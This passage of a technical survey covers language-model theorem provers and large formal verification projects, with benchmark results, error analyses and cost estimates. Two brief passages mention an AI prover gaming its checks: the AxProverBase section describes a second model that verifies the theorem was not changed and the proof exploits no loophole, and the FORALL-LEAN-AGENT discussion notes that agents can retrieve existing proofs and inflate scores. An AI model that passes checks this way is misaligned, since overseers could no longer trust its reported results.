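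A more serious objection is that a closer connection to the prover doesn't improve a bad plan. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from the claims in a sketch even if one of those claims is false. For example, the failed induction on powers of 4 described earlier had a false base case. A system that keeps sending such a claim to the prover, or splitting it into smaller ones, will never finish.

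The best defence against false claims is to look for them early. Nitpick or QuickCheck can refute many of them by finding a counterexample, and He and colleagues run both on every new proof state. *MechMath* (2026) extracts subgoals from failed Lean proofs, as APOLLO does, and has a model check whether each one is logically sound before the system tries to prove it. Its developers found that without this check, false subgoals from a flawed approach could trap the system in an endless loop.

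Some recent systems also let the planner revise the plan after a failure. In *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which helps prove that real-time systems meet their deadlines, one agent divides a lemma into subgoals and gives each to another agent. If an agent fails, it reports what went wrong and what information was missing. The first agent then changes the division but keeps every subgoal already proved. *Maestro* (2026) can prepare a new division of a theorem while a prover is still working on the old one, and switch when the new one is ready. It can also restate a lemma that the planner worded badly.

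A plan can change a great deal in this process. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a run on a theorem of Burnside about groups of prime degree. The first plan had six parts, the theorem and five results it needed. The system proved four of these results, but the statement of the fifth was too weak. The planner corrected it and added a lemma to supply what was missing. When the prover used up its repair budget on that lemma, the planner split it into smaller ones, and did the same for three others. The final plan had 32 parts.

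This run succeeded, but on Dalek-Bench, Tan's system also kept splitting claims and mostly made little progress. While a search is still running, productive and unproductive splitting can look much the same. An open goal may be false, or it may be true but need one more lemma, and counterexample tools can settle only some of these cases. For the rest, the decision to stop is a guess, usually made by setting a budget or asking a language model.

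## The case that stronger general models need none of the three

Simpler languages, closer coupling and training on corrections all make up for weaknesses in the model that writes the proof. Some researchers expect better general-purpose models to remove those weaknesses. In their view, a strong model needs only a plain loop: it writes a proof, the proof assistant checks it, and the model reads the errors and tries again. APOLLO's results fit this view, since it helped weak models a lot and the strongest prover hardly at all.

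Specialised provers also go out of date. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, point out that new versions of Lean and Mathlib come out so often that a system built for one version may soon lose its practical value. They add that general models used to need special training to write Lean, but recent ones have closed much of the gap.

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, was an early statement of this view. It reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps on its own but needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole formalisation. Much of the later evidence concerns whether a model can also provide that guidance.

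### A minimal agent

Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase to find out how much a simple loop can achieve. A general-purpose model receives the theorem, the surrounding file and information about its earlier attempts. It can do one round of searches before it writes a proof, which Lean compiles. If Lean rejects the proof, the model gets the errors. If the proof compiles but contains `sorry`, the model gets the goals left open at those points, so it can develop a long proof in stages. Once the proof compiles without `sorry`, a second model checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof doesn't exploit a loophole.

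To see which parts matter, Requena and colleagues added them one at a time and tested each version on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, using Claude Opus 4.5:

- **Independent attempts.** The model solved about 5% of the problems with 20 attempts each, and further attempts helped very little.
- **Feedback.** Showing the model its last attempt and the errors gave the largest improvement of any component. However, the model tended to repeat mistakes from earlier attempts.
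- **Memory.** This gave the second-largest improvement. One version showed the model its last five attempts in full. In another, the model kept short notes and updated them after each attempt. The notes led to 7% more proofs than the full attempts did, at a 20% lower total cost.
- **Search.** Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped too, but less than feedback or memory.

Gupta and colleagues, like Medley and Manolios, found that models did best when they saw only their latest attempt, but Opus 4.5 did better when it saw more than that, and best with a short summary. Memory and search also reduced errors involving names by 53% and syntax errors by 26%. Fine-tuning and simpler languages target the same kinds of error, so a loop with memory and search can partly replace them without any training.

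The choice of model mattered more inside the loop than outside it. Two Claude models and two Gemini 3 models all solved about 5% of the problems with 20 independent attempts, but in the loop the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. The Gemini models kept importing parts of older Lean and Mathlib versions, although the prompt specified the current ones. Bad imports caused 56% of the errors for Gemini 3 Flash, 33% for Gemini 3 Pro, and about 1% or less for the Claude models. The gap in the loop supports the claim that a better model gains more from the same loop, but the import errors also show that a capable model can waste much of its budget on one narrow mistake that a simple repair program could fix.

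The table compares AxProverBase with three more specialised systems. FATE-H is a set of advanced algebra problems and LeanCat covers category theory.

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | LeanCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.0% (184 attempts) | 2.0% (64 attempts) | 5.0% (32 attempts) |
| AxProverBase | 54.7% | 66.0% | 59.0% |
| Hilbert | 55.9% | – | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | 80.0% | – |

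AxProverBase's scores are for one run per problem, but a run can include 50 rounds of repair. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a much smaller model and did not run in the same loop, so AxProverBase's large lead over it doesn't show that specialised training is useless. The comparison with Hilbert is more informative, because Hilbert combines general reasoning with a specialised prover and splits theorems into smaller and smaller subgoals, yet a single run of it did only about as well as AxProverBase.

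Seed-Prover 1.5, the most elaborate system, did much better than either on competition mathematics when Requena and colleagues ran their tests. It combines specialised training with proof sketches, lemmas, library search and repair, and had a large compute budget of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem. But Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and general models have improved greatly since then. AxProverBase can use a newer one without retraining.

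### Coding agents as provers

Many researchers now use a general coding agent instead of a purpose-built loop. Such an agent can already edit files, run commands and read error messages, so it can treat a proof as another program that has to compile. *Beyond the Library* (2026) cites a project called Agentic Proof Automation, in which Claude Code completed 87% of 189 proof-engineering tasks with only one added tool, for checking Lean files.

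*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) gives Claude Code tools for inspecting a Lean file much as an experienced user would. It also adds LeanDex, which takes a question in ordinary language and searches several Lean libraries for relevant theorems. A generator writes a proof, and a verifier returns any errors it finds. The system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition without any special training.

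The approach also works outside Lean. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a new theorem in financial mathematics in Isabelle. The prompt was little more than a link to the article and an instruction to formalise it. After that, Traytel offered encouragement and occasionally suggested checking Isabelle's public archive for existing work. Traytel knew almost nothing about the subject, so could not have guided the mathematics. Claude finished the proof, which runs to more than 100,000 lines, after three weeks of nearly continuous work.

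Even here, Claude had some support. It used a tool that shows an agent the live state of Isabelle, as a human user would see it. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its usage limits, and Claude Opus 5 then continued from its notes and plans. The article, still a preprint, also supplied the mathematical argument, so the project was an easier test of planning than a theorem with no known proof would have been.

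Scores for coding agents should be read with some caution. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), which runs different agents under the same conditions, warns that leaked information and infrastructure errors can invalidate overall results. An agent with access to files or the web may find an existing proof instead of writing its own, and a crashed Lean server can look like a failed attempt.

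### Proofs about compiled software

The largest software results come from two AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for many open-source libraries. A fuzz test can find a crash but can't rule one out, because it tries only some of the possible inputs. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications of roughly this form:

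for every input x of up to 64 MB, running the program on x ends normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), "normally" excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. An entry point is the place where a test passes its input to the library. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

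Some of the theorems were false because the programs had bugs. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and prepared fixes for them. Changing the proof could not have helped in these cases, so the model had to recognise that the program needed repair.

The guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most phones and personal computers use other processors, so they run different machine code. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. In one case, the project also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows its published specification.

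Google DeepMind published its own project, AlphaProof Code, in November. It concerns libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe three main parts:

1. An agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance.
2. A formal model defines what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the processor architecture in most phones.
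3. A team of prover agents works without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

The agents proved several properties of how Signal sets up a conversation and keeps changing its keys, including forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has had access to it. The proofs contain about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives the lower figure of "over three million" lines.

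The work took four weeks, according to a WIRED report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. It found no new vulnerabilities. When the researchers ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This check is useful because a specification that accepted the flawed versions would have been too weak.

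EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the verified program was a small one that uses libsignal for one-to-one messages, not the whole library. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks as outside the proof. Side-channel attacks recover secrets from physical clues such as how long a computation takes.

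These projects show that general models can handle proofs far larger than a competition problem. They are weaker evidence that a plain loop is enough, because both needed a lot of machinery around the model. Only the machinery that helps the model find a proof, such as a program that chooses the next lemma, counts against the argument. Any proof about machine code needs a definition of what the instructions do and a specification to prove, whoever or whatever writes it. AlphaProof Code's agents divide up the work to some extent, so the system is more than one model retrying a file.

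### Who does the planning

Comparing attempts at the same theorem is a better test of how much planning machinery a strong model needs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Claude's initial attempts, which failed, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

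The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. The research group, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could see which pieces were ready to prove. Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which sped up checking, and stored a plain-language description of each statement so that agents could find and reuse it. In 11 days, dozens of agents produced about 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher gave occasional high-level instructions about which parts to do first.

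On its own, this result favours closer integration. The same model failed without a program to track the plan and succeeded with one.

Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second proof, which a newer model produced without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. A thousand agents used ordinary file editors, Lean, the version-control system Git and a shared database where they claimed tasks and shared notes. A lead agent divided up the work. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first project, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

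The second team, however, started with 47 proved lemmas from the first project, the necessary definitions, and a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. That list is a high-level proof sketch, but the first proof had needed 29,500 intermediate theorems. Even if the second needed far fewer, the agents must have worked out most of the smaller steps themselves.

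The newer model used general tools to do much of the planning that a special-purpose platform and a human manager had done before. This partly supports the plain-loop view, because developers may no longer need to write elaborate planning programs. But it also supports the integration view, because the work still depended on splitting the theorem, recording what remained to be proved and checking each part.

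Tool design can make a large difference even with a strong model. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics in Lean, compared its common agent loop with Claude Code, which also has its own tools for reading, searching and editing files. Claude Code solved 20 problems that the common loop did not. In 18 of these, both followed the same mathematical plan, but the common loop stopped with one or two gaps left. Its partial solutions added a median of 415 lines, compared with 1,402 in Claude Code's complete ones.

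One of the problems was Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where two curves meet. The common loop made 55 searches for existing theorems and wrote 442 lines, but left the central part unfinished. Claude Code made 38 searches and wrote 1,740 lines, including the missing theory. In this case, the plan was already sound, and the difficulty was to keep working through a long development.

Claude Code also cost less on these 20 problems, with a median of $56 compared with $120. This comparison favours Claude Code, because the common loop failed to solve these problems, and failed runs often accumulate costs until they reach a limit.

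Xu and colleagues found a larger effect on verification conditions, where AoA proved 92% and a text-editing agent using the same model proved 38%. The claim that strong models need none of the three approaches is therefore too broad. It fits specialised training best, since Claude Code and AxProverBase work well without their users having to train a model, although the companies that build general models may already train them on formal proofs. It fits the other two approaches less well, because a strong model still benefits from a convenient way to edit a proof and keep track of what is left to prove.

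### What a plain loop costs

Specialists also reply that a method can work and still be too expensive for a large project. AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across its benchmarks, including the problems it failed to solve. This is cheap for its performance. On PutnamBench, it used 4.2 million tokens per problem, compared with 1.88 billion for Hilbert. Most of AxProverBase's tokens were input, which costs less than output.

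Other general systems have higher reported costs. Numina-Lean-Agent cost about $50 per Putnam problem and up to $1,000 for a single one. Aleph, a commercial prover, cost $68 per problem on PutnamBench, where it led the public rankings when Requena and colleagues wrote their paper. They note that no public paper describes its architecture in detail, so we can't tell from its success whether a plain loop is enough. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports that Aleph scored 94% on 100 real-world software tasks, compared with 65% for Gemini 3 Pro.

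These amounts are small for one important theorem but add up over the many goals in a verified system. The earlier estimate of $0.9 million to $1.8 million for seL4 used AxProverBase's average cost. At Aleph's $68, even the lower count of 70,000 goals would cost about $4.8 million, though a Putnam problem is probably much harder than a typical goal in seL4.

The AxProverBase estimate assumes that a goal in an operating system costs as much to attempt as an average problem from AxProverBase's mathematics benchmarks. The estimate could be too high, because many seL4 goals are routine, and Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems that He and colleagues tested. It could also be too low, because AxProverBase's search tool covers Mathlib but not the thousands of definitions and lemmas in a project like seL4. The $12.60 also pays for an attempt whether or not it succeeds. AxProverBase failed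 on between 2% and 76% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, while verifying a kernel requires proving every goal.

A mixed system might cost much less. The 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues fine-tuned proved 77.6% of their seL4 theorems when combined with search and Sledgehammer. If it proved the same share of all 70,000 goals, about 15,700 would remain for a general agent. At $12.60 each, those would cost about $200,000, plus the cost of running the smaller model. The real figure would probably be higher, because the remaining goals would be the hardest. Still, the potential saving is a reason to use a small specialised model even if a general model could prove everything it proves.

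A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per proof, though. Requena and colleagues found that letting Opus 4.5 think longer before each attempt worked as well as giving it twice as many attempts, and cost significantly less. A stronger model that needs few repairs may therefore be cheaper than a weaker one that needs many. Small models have the clearest advantage on routine goals that they can usually prove on their own, especially in a project that rechecks thousands of such goals after every change. They could also work inside a general loop, and Requena and colleagues suggest using fine-tuned models in AxProverBase to improve its performance further.

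## Whether failed proofs go wrong in the details or in the plan

Some failed proofs follow a workable plan but contain a mistake in the details, such as an invented lemma name, a wrong type or a tactic that doesn't suit the goal. Others fail because the plan itself is faulty. It may use induction on the wrong variable, rely on a false claim or lack a lemma it needs.

If models usually plan well but get details wrong, simpler languages and automated provers should help most, because they handle the details. If models usually choose the wrong argument, changes near the reported error won't help, and the model has to plan better, through training, earlier feedback from the prover or greater general ability. Earlier evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5's Coq drafts in Lu and colleagues' study often had the right structure, but the models in Medley and Manolios's tests were bad at splitting a termination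 proof into parts.

An error message often doesn't show which kind of mistake caused it. In the earlier example of 0 + n = n, Lean gives the same message whether the model only has to cite a library lemma (a detail) or has to switch to induction because no lemma or automatic tactic is available (a new plan). A program that sorts failures by message would put both cases in the same category.

### What the error counts include

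Most error counts seem to show that failed proofs go wrong mainly in the details. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, reports a manual classification of 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1. In 47.3% of them, the model cited a theorem or definition that doesn't exist. In 32.7%, it misapplied a real theorem or tactic, and only 4.8% were basic format or syntax errors.

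*VeriSoftBench* (2026), which tests proofs inside whole Lean projects, has a similar result for a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, even after attempts at repair. A keyword search classified the first error message for each theorem that the model never proved. About 49% reported unknown identifiers, while type mismatches, unsolved goals and failed tactics each made up between 10% and 16%. The share of unknown identifiers was almost the same whether the model saw the full project or a curated selection from it, so curating the context did not stop the model from inventing names.

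But an invented name can be a mistake in the details or in the plan. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) gives the example of `Int.toNat_add_of_nonneg`, which is not in Mathlib. Lean has a lemma about adding nonnegative integers in this way, `Int.toNat_add`, so correcting the name might be enough. In other cases, the model may have cited a fact that is false or that nobody has proved. None of these counts separates wrong names from false or unproved facts.

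Two studies from 2025 have the same problem, and they describe much weaker models than today's. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, took 100 failed proofs from each of five provers. OpenAI's o4-mini diagnosed and labelled the errors, and human experts corrected its work. A proof could have several labels:

- Between 44% and 93% of each prover's failed proofs were incomplete.
- Between 43% and 78% misused automatic tactics.
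- Between 18% and 36% introduced redundant hypotheses.
- Between 1% and 20% failed to handle a complex inequality.

Redundant hypotheses make a proof harder to read but don't make it fail. An incomplete proof can lack one routine step or the whole argument. In one example, the prover had to find the limit of a sequence of integrals but never justified exchanging the limit and the integral, which is the main difficulty in the problem.

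The other study, *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used generated problems about Turing machines and about formulas that mix arithmetic with bit operations. Of roughly 182,000 error messages, 67% were classed as "hallucination", 23% as misused tactics, 5% as giving up and 4% as type mismatches. The hallucination category was very broad, including both invented tactics and a case where the model had started to prove an unrelated theorem.

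*LeanCat* (2025), a category theory benchmark, classifies bad plans as "math failure", where the strategy is wrong and "no Lean patch can make it true". Manual inspection of failed attempts at the harder problems found pure syntax errors much less often than semantic and strategic ones. *MathAdv* (2026) also compares failed and successful proofs, and describes many failures that start with a reasonable idea but break on a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or an invented lemma. A missing step may again be a fault in either the details or the plan, because supplying it may take one line or a new theory.

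### How the mix changes during repair

The mix of errors also depends on when they are counted. *Magenta* (2026) reports error counts at two stages for Leanstral, an agent that tests proofs in Lean before submitting them to an outside checker. Syntax errors made up 8.2% of the errors during Leanstral's own testing but 0.8% of those in rejected submissions, while the share of failed tactics and open goals rose from 42.7% to 63.8%. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took the same role, type mismatches were the most common error in rejected submissions. Leanstral had fixed more of its local mistakes than Codex had before submitting.

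*CAM-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of applied mathematics, shows a smaller shift. Errors with types and formal representation accounted for 50.8% of failures when models made independent attempts. They accounted for 45.6% of one proof-search agent's 57 failures and 38.7% of another's 75. Most of the remaining failures came from difficulty with building long proofs and from theory that Lean's library lacked.

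Isabelle rejected 69.8% of the 7.77 million steps that He and colleagues recorded in failed seL4 searches. These rejections don't explain why the theorems remained unproved, since the search could try another step after each one. Some of the remaining goals may have been impossible to prove because the benchmark had dropped a necessary assumption, in which case neither the model's plan nor its details were at fault.

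The strongest models still make planning errors. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests proofs about system designs written in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems. For one design, a cache that a processor uses to translate memory addresses, GPT-6 Astra proved a safety property (nothing bad ever happens), and all 30 of its helper lemmas passed the checker. It failed to prove a liveness property (something good eventually happens), which required lemmas showing that the system makes progress, for example that it eventually releases its locks. The model finally submitted the one-step proof it had written at the start, which the checker rejects in under a second. Fixing that step would not have helped, because the missing lemmas were most of the proof.

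### Proofs in a minimal language

One way to reduce ambiguous errors is to use a language with very little syntax and no library to remember. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models this way. The proofs use only propositional logic, which combines statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the prompt explains the whole language in a few pages.

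Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran each proof through a strict checker, which enforced every rule, and a lenient one, which repaired simple syntax errors and overlooked small slips, such as taking the left half of an "and" when the proof needed the right half. The lenient checker still rejected serious logical errors, so a proof that failed the strict check but passed the lenient one had a sound plan.

For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of proofs that passed. The first set contains 400 fairly simple problems. The second contains 200 problems in which the model has to prove that a circuit with a wrong output contains at least one faulty gate.

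| Model | Simple, strict | Simple, lenient | Circuits, strict | Circuits, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 44 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 12 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 97 | 3 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both did badly on the circuit problems under the strict checker, but for different reasons. About four in five of GPT-5.1's failures disappeared under the lenient checker, compared with fewer than one in twenty of Claude's. A simpler language or a program that fixes small slips would help GPT-5.1 a lot and Claude hardly at all. Across all 24 models, the lenient checker raised scores on the simple problems by an average of 19 percentage points.

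Arkoudas and Batzoglou also sorted the proofs that still failed by their first error. Weaker models mostly failed on syntax, while stronger models' first errors were more often logical, such as using a fact that the proof had not established. On a third set of 300 harder problems, though, most of Grok-4's first errors were in syntax. OpenAI's o3 also appeared to make many syntax errors there, but it had often given up and returned an empty proof, which the checker couldn't parse.

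Fixing the first error may also only expose the next one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou read 30 of GPT-5's proofs that had failed on syntax and found that most also contained a logical error further down. Counting only first errors therefore understates the number of logical errors in proofs that also have bad syntax.

Even a logical error doesn't have to mean a bad plan. In one proof, GPT-5.2 invalidly derived A15 from "A16 or A15". Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one such step from each logically flawed proof by nine leading models, between 58 and 161 steps per model, and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. Every model correctly rejected all of its own steps. These mistakes look like lapses in long proofs rather than gaps in knowledge, and a model that rechecked each step separately could find them. But finding an invalid step doesn't supply a valid one, and the model may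 have taken the invalid step because its plan left no valid way to continue.

These results may not carry over directly to Lean. The models had almost no experience of the language they were tested in and no chance to correct their work after seeing the checker's output. They also had no library to draw on, so one of the most common sources of error in Lean could not arise.

### The Natural Number Game without names

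A model may also appear to plan well because it remembers how similar proofs go. Li (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms, with 0 + n = n among its first theorems. Li replaced names such as `add` and `succ` with increasingly random strings but kept the logical structure. The prompt contained all the definitions, earlier theorems and permitted tactics, so the models did not need to remember a library.

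A noise level λ between 0 and 1 controlled the renaming. The probability of replacing each character was

P = λ^2.5

so a level of 0.4 changed about 10% of the characters and a level of 1 changed them all. The program also inserted and deleted some characters. Five models attempted 68 theorems five times at each of six noise levels, for a total of 10,200 proofs.

Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001). The changes were not statistically significant for DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.157), GPT-5 (p = 0.086) or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.308). All five took significantly longer to answer.

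Li concludes that the last three models, which are trained to reason at length, work from the structure of the problem, while the other two rely partly on familiar names. The evidence for the claim about the last three is weaker, because a non-significant result doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same, and GPT-5's p-value is fairly close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The renamed theorems also keep the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognise, although Li found no mention of it in the models' output. Partial renaming sometimes reduced accuracy more than complete renaming, perhaps because half-familiar names are misleading.

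Still, some models can evidently prove simple theorems about unfamiliar terms when given every relevant fact. This suggests that unknown identifiers appear in large projects partly because the right fact is hard to find among thousands, which a search tool can help with. We can't tell whether the models that did worse had lost track of a lemma or of the plan, because Li changed the names that both depend on.

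### Giving the model a correct plan

A better test is to give a model a correct plan and measure what still fails. Researchers have often made a less direct comparison, between proofs in ordinary language and proofs in Lean. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct informal proofs for almost 83% of a set of PutnamBench problems, while the best formal prover tested, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of the benchmark. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) cites a similar gap and argues that the usual training of provers discourages deep reasoning. But these figures compare different models, so they don't show that one model had a plan it couldn't formalise. Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved 87.9% of PutnamBench in Lean, which greatly narrowed the gap.

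In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues split correct proofs of ten bit-arithmetic problems into 356 steps and asked models to choose the lemma for each one. OpenAI's o4-mini got 352 steps right (98.9%), but it solved only two of 100 whole problems with the same lemmas available. If errors were independent, 98.9% accuracy over about 36 steps would produce a complete proof about two-thirds of the time, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in deciding which steps to take. The paper contrasts o4-mini's 98.9% with a 12% success rate on whole proofs, but the 12% is from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which got only 72% of the steps right.

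Yu and colleagues supplied whole solutions in ordinary language, which did not help. With 3,200 attempts per problem, one DeepSeek prover solved 50.6% of the problems when it wrote its own reasoning and 49.2% when it also had a solution to follow. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of detail in the solutions, but the plan was wrong in the example they give, a proof that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions. The supplied solution, which they describe as correct at a high level, looks at remainders after division by 7. This can't rule out integer solutions, because if x and y are both multiples of 7, x³ + y⁴ leaves remainder 0, and so does 7. The model succeeded on its own by using 13 instead.

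A cleaner experiment would use theorems that a model has failed to prove but that have a known formal proof. The model would get the same budget in each of three conditions: more attempts without help, a sketch of the known proof, or the exact names and statements of the lemmas used in that proof. If the sketch led to far more successful proofs than the lemmas did, the main problem would be planning. *ProofGap* (2026) could supply material for part of this experiment, since it contains 26,116 proof tasks taken from the steps of textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis.

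Researchers would need to control how much help the model gets. A very detailed sketch leaves it almost nothing to prove, and a list of lemmas can reveal the plan. For 0 + n = n, a list containing only `Nat.zero_add` gives the whole proof. Researchers would have to try sketches at several levels of detail and mix the useful lemmas with ones the proof doesn't need.

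## Whether repairing a failed proof beats trying again

Every repair uses time and compute that could have gone to a fresh attempt. A system that makes 16 attempts at each theorem and then repairs the failures will usually prove more theorems than one that stops after 16, but so will a system that makes 32 attempts. Researchers can therefore show that repair helps only by comparing it with fresh attempts that use the same total time and compute.

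In an early test with equal compute, Baldur's repairs beat fresh attempts by about 1.5 percentage points. For ordinary programs, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repair did not always beat the same number of new samples, especially when the budget was small, and that it was hard to predict when repair would help. Starting from more varied first drafts helped more than repairing each draft more times.

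### When a repair is worth its cost

Li and colleagues derive a simple condition. Suppose a fresh attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability d, and a repair of a failed attempt succeeds with probability r. If a system makes m fresh attempts and n − m repairs, its chance of proving the theorem is

1 − (1 − d)^m × (1 − r)^(n − m)

Replacing fresh attempts with repairs raises the chance of proving a theorem only if each repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. Li and colleagues' loop mixes the two at random, and a budget of 64 attempts gives about 5 fresh attempts and 59 repairs on average. If a fresh attempt has a 2% chance of success and a repair has a 1% chance, this mix proves the theorem 50% of the time, compared with 73% for 64 fresh attempts. If the theorem is harder, and a fresh attempt has only a 0.1% chance while a repair still has a 1% chance, the mix succeeds 45%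 of the time and fresh attempts only 6%.

The condition assumes that both kinds of attempt use the same amount of compute. If a repair uses c times as much compute as a fresh attempt, r has to be more than about c × d when d is small.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on miniF2F. They sorted its 244 problems by how many attempts the original Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had needed, then gave their retrained version 64 attempts at each. The table shows how many it solved, calculated from their percentages.

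| Strategy | Easy (180) | Medium (26) | Hard (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts only | 180 | 20 | 4 |
| One attempt, then repairs only | 176 | 16 | 5 |
| Random mix | 179 | 20 | 7 |
| Mix guided by a model that rates failed proofs | 180 | 22 | 10 |

Repair helped most on the problems the original model had failed to solve in 64 attempts, although the guided mix also solved two more medium problems than fresh attempts did. Repairs worked better combined with fresh attempts than alone. These results are consistent with the condition, but the numbers are small.

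Repairs can also require fewer output tokens than fresh attempts. On PutnamBench, the original model generated an average of 10,146 tokens per fresh attempt, while the retrained model averaged 3,555 in the random mix. Total output fell from 925 million tokens to 476 million, but total input rose from 54 million to 510 million because each repair prompt contains a failed proof and its errors. Retraining may account for part of the drop in output, since it could have made the model's answers shorter in general.

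### Repairing single steps during a search

Most systems start repair after a whole proof has failed. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, tested repair inside a step-by-step search, where the system can either repair or try again each time Lean rejects a tactic.

At each proof state in their search, a retrieval tool finds relevant lemmas, and then ReProver, a small model, suggests K tactics. When Lean rejects a tactic, a larger repair model receives the proof state, the failed tactic and the error message, and suggests a replacement. The system repairs each tactic at most R times, so it tries at most K × (1 + R) tactics per state. With R = 0, the search runs without repair. Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter repair model on their mutated proofs.

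In the paper's example, the goal is n + 0 = n and the failed tactic is `rw [add_comm]`, which is meant to swap the two terms of the sum. The repair model replaces it with `rw [Nat.add_zero]`, which rewrites n + 0 as n.

Both models always give the same output for the same input, so repeating a search with the same K would gain nothing, and the alternative to repair is to raise K. Deng and colleagues tested every combination of four values of K and four of R on 1,990 theorems from the LeanDojo benchmark, with a limit of 600 seconds per theorem. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved, followed by the mean time per theorem.

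| K | No repair | One repair | Three repairs | Extra theorems with three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% (29.7 s) | 9.0% (30.3 s) | 9.4% (33.0 s) | 45 |
| 3 | 20.9% (54.9 s) | 23.8% (83.9 s) | 24.3% (97.1 s) | 68 |
| 5 | 29.9% (116.0 s) | 33.5% (191.6 s) | 34.0% (236.7 s) | 82 |
| 8 | 34.8% (200.5 s) | 38.7% (367.3 s) | 38.8% (485.7 s) | 80 |

Repair added between 45 and 82 proved theorems, and the first repair accounted for 84–96% of them. At K = 8, the second and third repairs together proved only three more theorems and lengthened the search by nearly two minutes per theorem. At K = 5 and K = 8, the search with repair also missed a few theorems that the search without it had proved, because it was slower and ran out of time.

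Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment on competition-style problems from Lean Workbook, with K = 5 and without the retrieval tool. On 89 test theorems, the search proved 17 without repair, 27 with one repair and 28 with two. On another 98 theorems, it proved 21, 39 and 42. In both sets, the search with repair also proved every theorem it had proved without repair. These gains are proportionally much larger than on LeanDojo, but the experiment did not include a run with a higher K for comparison.

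### Does it win at equal time?

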